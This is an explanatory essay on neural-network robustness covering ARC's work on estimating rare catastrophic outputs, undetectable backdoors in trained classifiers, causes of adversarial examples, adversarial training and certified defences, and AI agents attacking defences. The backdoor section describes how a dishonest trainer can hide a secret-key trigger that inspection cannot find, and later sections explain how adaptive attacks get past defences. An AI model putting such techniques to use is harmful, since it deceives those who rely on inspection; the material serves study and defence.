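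*Competing with sampling*, ARC's account of its plans in 2025, gives an example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one output in a million. You would need about 10^18 random tests to measure the chance of a catastrophe directly. But if you know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, you can measure each with about a million tests and multiply the results to get 10^−18.

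If the conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The method's accuracy therefore depends on the quality of the explanation. ARC responds that such a strong connection would have a cause somewhere in the model, and that a good explanation would include it.

These explanations are meant for computers to use, not for people to read. They can be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided a computer can use them to make accurate estimates. This avoids the problem that Hendrycks and Hiscott raise, but it gives up on human understanding. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a computer estimate the network's average output at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computing. The estimate must also be "mechanistic",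 meaning that it follows from the network's structure rather than from observed examples. ARC has no formal definition of this word, so the conjecture isn't fully precise.

ARC's main result so far is about networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such a network without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if the sum entering a neuron follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is about 0.4. The next layer's sums depend on these averages and on how the neurons vary together, so the method tracks both. More accurate versions also track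 how far the distributions depart from a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks with a fixed number of layers, the method is faster than random testing by a factor proportional to the network's width, provided the estimate has to be precise enough. The proof assumes a simpler kind of neuron than most real networks use, but their experiments used ordinary ones. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than random testing for the same amount of computing with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than random testing.

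The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With the same amount of computation as 5,695 random tests, it could estimate the probability of an event that happened about once in 570,000 inputs, with a typical error of under 30%. That many random tests would have only about a 1% chance of producing the event even once. If the method worked on real models, it would be useful to people worried about rare catastrophes.

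However, Wu and colleagues' guarantees do not extend to trained networks, which are the ones people want to explain. The team also used its estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. The researcher who wrote about AlphaZero admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using learned structure.

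In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says it is very likely that everything a network does has an explanation. He puts the chance that finding these explanations is practical at "less than 50-50", and the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. These estimates make it hard to call the random-network result more than a first step.

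Cryptography also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a network can be explained from its finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis could tell which of two equivalent programs it began as. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them afterwards could be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record the network's structure as it forms during training, which requires access to the training process.

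### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Someone who gets a model from another company usually can't watch its training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the company can use the training to hide a backdoor in the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate, and the bank finds nothing wrong when it tests it. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

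Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest company could plant a backdoor like this in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Someone without the key who can only send inputs and see outputs could not feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee relies on digital signatures, which computers also use to check that software updates are genuine. It doesn't cover a bank that looks inside the model.

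A stronger result holds even when inspectors have everything, including the weights and the training data. For two simple training methods, no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without. The dishonest company can use exactly the data and training procedure that the bank asked for and tamper only with the procedure's random numbers.

The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. For one of the training methods, these are problems about grids of points called lattices, which cryptographers also use to build codes. Anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve these problems. Nobody has proved that they are hard, but researchers have long tried to solve them without success.

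For models made in these two ways, the theorem applies to every practical method of inspection, including any that interpretability researchers might invent. It also affects proofs of robustness. Suppose a training method always produced models that no small change to an input could fool. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in models trained by this method, there would be other models that no efficient test could distinguish from the robust ones, but in which a slight change to any input could produce a wrong answer. An efficient checker that never approved a vulnerable model would therefore have to reject nearly all the robust ones too.

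The two training methods are much simpler than the ones behind modern language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their stronger result extends to other popular methods. The theorem also concerns a trainer who sets out to deceive, so it gives no reason to think that an honestly trained model contains anything hidden in this way. Backdoors that attackers plant by adding bad examples to the training data are probably easier to find, since existing statistical tests catch many of them.

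An inspection that finds no problems can't by itself show that a model from an untrusted source is safe. The buyer needs evidence about how the seller trained the model. In principle, the buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and require the seller to prove mathematically that the training followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and they don't help a buyer who relies on the seller to choose the procedure.

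The buyer could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive a little more training. Adding random noise to every input can mask the small changes that trigger a backdoor, if the buyer knows roughly how large those changes are. But a seller who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design the backdoor to respond to larger changes, and enough noise to mask those might make the model useless for ordinary loan applications.

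## Why can small changes to an input fool a network?

The adversarial examples of 2013 showed that tiny changes to an input can fool a network even when nobody has planted a backdoor in it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions about whether anyone can fix the problem.

### Many small pushes

Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed the networks' largely linear response, began with the simplest possible classifier, which bases its answer on a single weighted total of the input values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that these run from 0 to 1, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that an attacker may change each value by 8/255. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers the rest, so all the changes push the total the same way:

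*shift = 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47*

If the attacker picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would then depend on the square root of the number of values:

*shift = √150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12*

This is why a classifier can ignore random noise and still fail when someone chooses the noise.

Whether 47 is enough to change the answer depends on how much the total normally varies. If a picture's values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total would typically vary by about 1, so a change of 47 would be far larger than normal. Real pictures have large areas of similar colour, which can make the total vary more, but the effect is still easy to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of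 its range raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

Deep networks are not linear, but many of their parts nearly are, because that makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attacked them as they would a linear model. They calculated whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the network's error, then changed every pixel by the same amount in that direction. This single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, up from about 1%.

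The linear explanation suggests that the problem may be fixable. A network with enough neurons can in principle compute a function that resists small changes, and Goodfellow and colleagues thought that better training methods might make less linear networks practical. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The linear explanation also leaves open why training gives weight to such faint patterns.

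### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the faint patterns help a network predict the label. Training rewards right answers, so the network uses anything in the picture that leads to them. It can use a barely visible texture to identify a cat, just as it can use the ears. The researchers call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label in ordinary pictures but a small change to the picture can make it indicate the wrong label. They use "feature" for any measurable property of the input, whether or not a network represents it.

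They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. First they trained an ordinary network. Then they altered each training picture slightly so that the network put it in the next class on the list, and they changed the label to match. For example, they altered each cat picture so that the network classified it as a deer, and labelled it "deer". Spread evenly over a picture, the alterations would move each colour value by about 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. To a person, the altered pictures looked like normal photographs with every label wrong.

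Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered pictures with the true labels. It got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for random guessing. If it had learned what a person sees in the training pictures, it would have called cats deer and scored close to zero. In another version, the researchers picked the target class for each picture at random, and the new network scored 63.3%. A network trained on the original pictures and labels scored 95.3%.

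The second network was never trained on a picture of a deer labelled "deer", but it could recognise many deer. The likely explanation is that the first network relied on faint patterns found in real deer pictures. Fooling it meant adding those patterns to pictures of cats, and the second network learned to associate them with the label "deer".

A control experiment supports this. Ilyas and colleagues altered the pictures using a network trained to resist small changes. Such a network should depend less on faint patterns. This time the new network got only 5.8% of the true labels right and gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had mostly learned from the visible animals. The researchers also built pictures that kept mainly the patterns the resistant network responded to. A network trained on these with no special defence classified 21.9% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with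 0% for one trained on the originals.

The idea also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, since both have learned the same faint patterns from similar pictures. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those which learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network.

If this is right, the network is doing what training rewards, so removing faults from the training method won't be enough to solve the problem. Someone also has to specify which predictive patterns the network should ignore.

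### Objections to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several responses. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the alterations might contain faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of an ear, and found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version with random labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such leakage happens but said it can't explain the accuracy in the version with shifted labels, where the visible features all point to the wrong answer.

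Eric Wallace argued that the new network might just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment worked between networks of different designs, so the new network couldn't be copying weights. They said it could be copying the patterns that the old network used, but that this was their own hypothesis, since those patterns would help on real pictures only if they were predictive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned how useful the patterns are, noting that researchers had extracted them from one type of network, trained on labelled pictures.

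Nakkiran (2019) raised the most informative objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran altered pictures so that one network gave a wrong answer while ten others still gave the right one. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new attacks, the network trained on them got only 2.5% of the true labels right. These attacks seem to exploit quirks of a single network that carry no information about real pictures.

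Nakkiran also gave an example in which better training would fix the problem. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule can tell them apart even after very large changes to the pixels. But changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), could fool a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels. Stopping training early gave a robust network.

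Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example came from useful patterns. They argued that fixing the quirks would still leave the useful patterns for attackers to exploit. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats adversarial examples that come from quirks separately from those that come from useful patterns. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) adds superposition as another possible cause.

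### Geometry in many dimensions

If a classifier makes any mistakes, perhaps almost every input must be close to one it gets wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial task. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that describes a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on.

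On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, from zero. If we call one coordinate "height", nearly all points are close to the equator, where the height is zero. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, and its mistakes all surround the north pole, as far as possible from most other points. To cover 1% of the sphere, that region must reach down to a height of about 0.10. A typical point near the equator is therefore only about 0.10 from a mistake, while two random points are about 1.4 apart.

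No other arrangement of the mistakes does better. In a sphere with *n* dimensions, the limit is roughly:

*average distance to the nearest mistake ≤ z / √n*

Here *z* is chosen so that the share of a bell curve lying more than *z* standard deviations above its average equals the classifier's error rate. It is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore only about doubles the distance, to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18.

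The limit doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, which is possible here because a point's distance from the centre always gives the right answer. A network whose design suited the task learned to measure that distance. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which photographs are not.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved closer to real pictures by treating them as points in a cube, with each value between 0 and 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns no more than half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a mistake, with a probability of at least:

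*1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)*

*U* measures how tightly the pictures in the class are packed. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole cube and larger if they are concentrated in part of it. At *U* = 1, a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.97% of pictures. That is tiny compared with the length of about 12 produced by moving all 150,528 values by 8/255.

But photographs are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels tend to match and most of the cube is static. If each value in one class could vary over only a tenth of its range, *U* would be 10^150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 235. That is more than the distance between two random points in the cube, which is about 158. The standard threat model limits the change to each pixel, and at a limit of 8/255 the formula also guarantees nothing, even when *U* is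 1.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more pixels doesn't in itself make robustness harder. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical ones. For the best possible classifier, the change needed to fool it grows in proportion to the enlargement, so enlarging the pictures doesn't help an attacker. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also found that vulnerability increased with the size of the input, but it tested the networks people train, not the best possible ones. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the pictures, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

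A newer explanation is that the pictures a network assigns to a class vary in far more ways than real photographs of that class do. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with random static and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it was, for example, a cat. They made many such pictures and estimated how many independent directions the pictures varied in. The estimate was about 3,060 for a standard network whose inputs have 3,072 values, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. If the pictures that a network calls cats extend in nearly every direction, a small change is enough to turn any photograph of a dog into one of them.

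Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones accepted pictures that varied in fewer directions, though even the most robust network had about 250. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish whether having fewer directions makes a network more robust or the reverse. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, since the figure of 10 comes from photographs alone, and people can also recognise a cat in a sketch or through static.

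### Accuracy, data and computing

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why nobody has a robust classifier. Such a classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet.

A robust classifier might also exist but be less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial task with two kinds of clue. One clue is hard for an attacker to alter but matches the right answer only 95% of the time. The others are very faint. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted by 0.03 towards the right answer. Each is almost useless alone, but their average points to the right answer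 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each one by 0.06 can reverse all the shifts, making their average wrong 99.9% of the time.

After such an attack, an input whose true answer is "yes" usually has a strong clue for "yes" and faint clues for "no". An unaltered input whose true answer is "no" looks the same whenever its strong clue happens to be wrong. A classifier can't tell these apart, so it has to get one of them wrong. The first case is 19 times as common as the second, which leads to this limit:

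*accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × error rate on ordinary inputs*

A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. One that uses only the strong clue is right on 95% of both. More data can't remove this trade-off, but a strong clue that was always right could, because a classifier could then ignore the faint clues without losing accuracy.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the classes in real image collections are well separated. If pictures from different classes are always more than twice the attacker's limit apart, a classifier can give every input within that limit of a picture the same label as the picture, without conflict. An accurate and robust rule therefore exists for those pictures, and the paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". This is good evidence that photographs differ from the artificial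 task, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule would work on new pictures or that training could find it.

Finding such a rule may take more training examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies two classes, each with examples scattered in a bell curve around its own centre. One example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of values in each input.

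Suppose an input has 10,000 values. The centre of one class has +1 or −1 in each position, the centre of the other is its exact opposite, and each example adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that used a single training example from the first class as its weights would give new members of that class a score of around 10,000, give or take 2,600, and any score above zero would count as correct. But its weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit the noise in every one of them. Changing each value by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000, which makes it negative. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 1. A change of the same size then lowers the score by only about 5,800, so the classifier is still right.

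This problem would be solvable but would require a lot of training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses how much the amount of training data matters for robustness.

Bubeck and colleagues doubted that a lack of data was the main obstacle to robustness. If you had a list of candidate classifiers and knew that one of them was robust, you could test them all on attacked versions of the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples you need grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, so a list of 2^1,000 candidates takes about 1,000 times as many examples as a list of two. You may be able to collect that many examples, but testing 2^1,000 candidates would take more computation than is feasible.

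Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task whose inputs contain an easy clue that small changes can destroy and a sturdy clue hidden in a few randomly chosen directions. Along those directions, the data look so much like ordinary noise that the sturdy clue barely shows up in simple averages. The researchers proved that any method that learns only from averages over the data would need exponentially many averages to find it. Most known learning methods are of this kind, including the usual way of training neural networks. The proof doesn't need an unproved assumption such as P being different from NP, but it does need data built to hide the clue.

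### How people compare

Human vision is the best evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and hard to fool, and Bubeck and colleagues use it to argue against their first possibility. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some image tests, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore.

Such changes can slightly influence people too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed 396 people pairs of pictures with no time limit. Each pair contained two versions of the same photograph. The researchers had added a change to one version that made networks see, for example, a cat, and had added the mirror image of that change to the other as a control. The photograph didn't show a cat, but participants had to choose the version that looked more like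 one. They chose the version that fooled the networks about 6 percentage points more often than chance. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 steps per value, and larger ones had a stronger effect.

Other studies used stranger images, such as patterns resembling television static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could reliably predict how machines would label these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance under stricter controls.

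Adversarial changes have only a small effect on people. In Nakkiran's tests, a standard attack of up to 8 steps, designed for one network, made a different network give the attacker's chosen answer about half the time. That rate is a fairer comparison with people than the 99% success rate against the intended network, because nobody can calculate the most damaging change for a particular person's brain. We therefore don't know how people would do against an attacker with white-box knowledge of their brains, but they clearly resist the changes that transfer easily between networks.

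### Which limits apply to photographs?

The theorems about two kinds of clue, about extra examples and about hidden directions all rely on data that researchers designed. They prove that robustness can involve trade-offs or be impractical, but not that this is true for photographs. The theorem about the cube applies to any pictures that meet its conditions, but nobody can measure *U* for photographs, and if photographs are tightly packed, the theorem may guarantee nothing about them.

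One geometric result holds however photographs are distributed. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Nic Ford and others that it applies to any classifier, human or machine, that random noise sometimes fools. Suppose we add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a picture's 150,528 values. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions wrong, at least half of all the noisy versions are within a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, of a picture it gets wrong. The noise itself moved the picture by about 39. For most noisy versions to be more than 1 away from any such picture, the classifier would have to be wrong less than once in 10^23 tries. A change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each value by less than one step of brightness.

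This limits real networks, since many of them make mistakes on noisy pictures. The limit applies to classifiers that make even rare mistakes, but it gives no reason to think a classifier couldn't correctly label every noisy version of a clear photograph, as people may come close to doing.

The relabelling experiment also used real photographs, and it showed that training creates an obstacle, because a network learns fragile patterns when they raise its score. Removing these patterns may reduce accuracy where the visible evidence is ambiguous, but the success of human vision suggests that the visible evidence is enough for most photographs. None of these results rules out a network that relies on visible evidence.

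## What has a decade of work on robustness achieved?

One way to stop a network from relying on fragile patterns is to make those patterns unreliable during training. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, does this by altering each training picture to fool the network, then training the network to give the right answer anyway.

### Training on attacked pictures

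Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

*choose the weights that minimise the average of (the highest loss that any allowed change to a picture can cause)*

In adversarial training, the attacker changes the picture to make the loss as high as possible, and the trainer changes the weights to make that maximum as low as possible. Suppose one setting of the weights has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 3.0 on attacked ones, while another has 0.4 and 0.9. The second setting is better under the adversarial training objective, even though the first is better under the ordinary one.

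Finding the worst possible change takes too long in a large network, so adversarial training uses a good attack instead. The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step. Adversarial training now usually takes several smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale for pixel values, and keeps every value within 8 of its original.

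Suppose one value in the picture is 100, so the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. The value starts at a random point in that range, say 97. The computer calculates that a higher value would increase the loss and moves it to 99. It adjusts every other value in the same step, then recalculates, because the effect of each value depends on the rest. If the direction stays the same, the first value goes to 101, 103, 105 and 107, and then stops at 108. After the tenth step, the computer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture, as in ordinary training, and goes on to the next example.

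The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. It also worsens a known problem, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks partway through training and then falls significantly. The network seems to memorise its attacked training pictures, which fits the theoretical result that robustness can require more training examples than ordinary accuracy.

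Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. If the ten steps miss a damaging change, the network is not trained to resist it, and a better attack may find it later.

### Guarantees from noise

Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system adds random bell-curve noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the picture to change that answer. If a share *p* of the noisy copies get the winning answer, and *p* is more than half, no change shorter than *R* can alter the result:

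*R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a share *p* of a bell curve to lie below it. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so with *p* = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 the certified distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, with 90% of the cloud labelled "cat". When the attacker moves the picture, the whole cloud moves with it. The attacker can succeed with the shortest move if everything not labelled "cat" lies behind a flat boundary, which would be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. Moving the picture 0.64 towards that boundary puts half the cloud on each side, and any shorter move leaves "cat" with a majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance without knowing more about the network than the share of noisy copies given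 each label.

In practice, nobody knows *p* exactly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to classify 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and make a cautious estimate of *p* from the results. The system abstains unless that estimate is above half. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

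A distance of 0.64 is fairly small. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. If an attacker changes every value equally, a certificate of 0.64 covers changes of only about 3/255 per value. To cover 8/255 at the same noise level, more than 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to get the same answer. Doubling the noise would double the distance for the same *p*, but it would also make the pictures harder to recognise, so *p* would fall. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer can be certified.

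### The record on small pictures

Researchers usually measure progress by attacking CIFAR-10 pictures, with the change to each pixel limited to 8/255. The leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counts a picture as correct only if the network withstands all four. A 2019 model that learned from extra unlabelled pictures scores 59.53%. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the record later rose from 70.69% to 71.07% in 2023, and then to 73.71% with their own model in 2024.

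*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top entry is now at 75.28%. That entry uses the same network design as the model by Bartoldson and colleagues. The survey appeared in July 2026 but includes no CIFAR-10 model newer than 2024, so the leaderboard record seems to have stood for about two years, perhaps partly because many researchers moved on to language models.

Raising accuracy under attack from 60% to 75% is real progress, and it has lasted. But the best model still misclassifies a quarter of the pictures when an attacker can make nearly invisible changes to them, even though the test has only ten classes.

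Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and few companies would accept that loss of accuracy to stop an attack they have never seen. The record holder gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right, while the best undefended network gets 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, the average loss was 17.5 points.

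### What more computing would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the record was low simply because nobody had trained a large enough model on enough pictures. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, produced by image generators, and fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form it is:

*loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E*

The first term shrinks as the number of weights, *N*, grows, and the second shrinks as the number of training images, *D*, grows. *E* stays the same however large *N* and *D* get. The fuller version also accounts for how realistic the synthetic images are.

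The formula showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for the number of images it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size scored about 1 point higher with the same amount of compute. More compute then produced the 73.71% record.

The long-range prediction was much less encouraging: even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their best model, and gave the same pictures to GPT-4. They judged that 727 no longer showed what the label said. Some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the 727, the attack had produced something that looked like another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

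If people correctly labeled every picture that the model got right, they would average about 90% on the whole test, close to the predicted ceiling. Robustness research's most precise goal is slightly wrong, because its threat model assumes that a change of 8 steps never changes the right answer, and on pictures this small that is sometimes false.

The faulty pictures do not explain why networks do worse than people, though. Removing them raises the model's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points. The human figures are rough because they come from three researchers, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people.

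Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times what their record model took, and would keep 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024 busy for about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates so far beyond the data that it could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also assumes that methods stay the same, though the study itself found ways to reduce the computation needed. Still, it is good evidence that more computing power won't be enough without better methods.

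### Why so many defences failed

Adversarial training has held up unusually well for a defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence is too routine to count as a research contribution, so researchers tend to report several breaks in one paper. Single papers broke ten defences in 2017, eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022.

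The most common reason for a false claim of robustness is a hidden gradient. Attacks like the ten-step one depend on the gradient to determine which direction to move each brightness value in. Suppose a defence rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the network. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss. The attack then has no direction to follow and fails, which makes the defence look perfect. But 105 becomes 112, so raising a value from 100 to 105 in the picture raises the network's input by 16, and the defence may even have helped the attacker.

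An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it by leaving it out when calculating which way to move each value, then putting it back to check whether the altered picture works. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Other defences need other adjustments. If a defence uses a second network to detect altered pictures, for instance, the attacker looks for a change that fools both networks.

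Researchers who invent a defence have little reason to work hard at breaking it, and a standard attack that fails looks like good news. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, compared more than 100 attack implementations and found that only a few outperformed all the rest, so a defence can easily look strong because its inventors tested it with a weak attack.

An attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who can't, so if a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, something is probably hiding the gradient. The automatic testing tool presented in *Auto-ART* (2026) checks for a large difference between the two before running its full tests. Standard tests like AutoAttack have also made exaggerated claims harder to sustain. But they use a fixed set of attacks, so a leaderboard score is only an upper limit on robustness, which a new attack could lower.

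### AI agents as attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts that for years the best way to test an image defence was for an expert to study it and write an attack. If AI agents could do this, researchers could test every new defence against an adaptive attack before publishing it.

Carlini and colleagues built a test of this ability from 75 defences. They took 51 from code that researchers released with their papers and 24 from a course on breaking defences, which uses short, clean code. The agent gets the code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it can change them, and succeeds if it cuts the defended network's accuracy by more than half.

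In the version presented at a conference in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

The low score on real code shouldn't reassure anyone who relies on those defences. In an earlier round of the test, Carlini and colleagues found that the best agent got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient from 22, and broke 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a programming library, because they kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Many of these failures are ordinary programming problems unrelated to robustness.

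Models have become much better programmers since 2025, so these scores are probably out of date. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

Image classifiers may be fragile because they still aren't very good at recognizing images, and they may become robust as they improve. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because the best programs are far stronger than any person. Go also avoids several difficulties with images, because an attacker can only make legal moves, everyone agrees on who won, and a program doesn't have to play worse against ordinary opponents to be safe from unusual ones.

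Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker learned to make KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was weak enough for amateurs to beat. One of the researchers used the same trick to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

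KataGo's developers had not tried to defend it against such attacks, so the result did not show whether a defence would work. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

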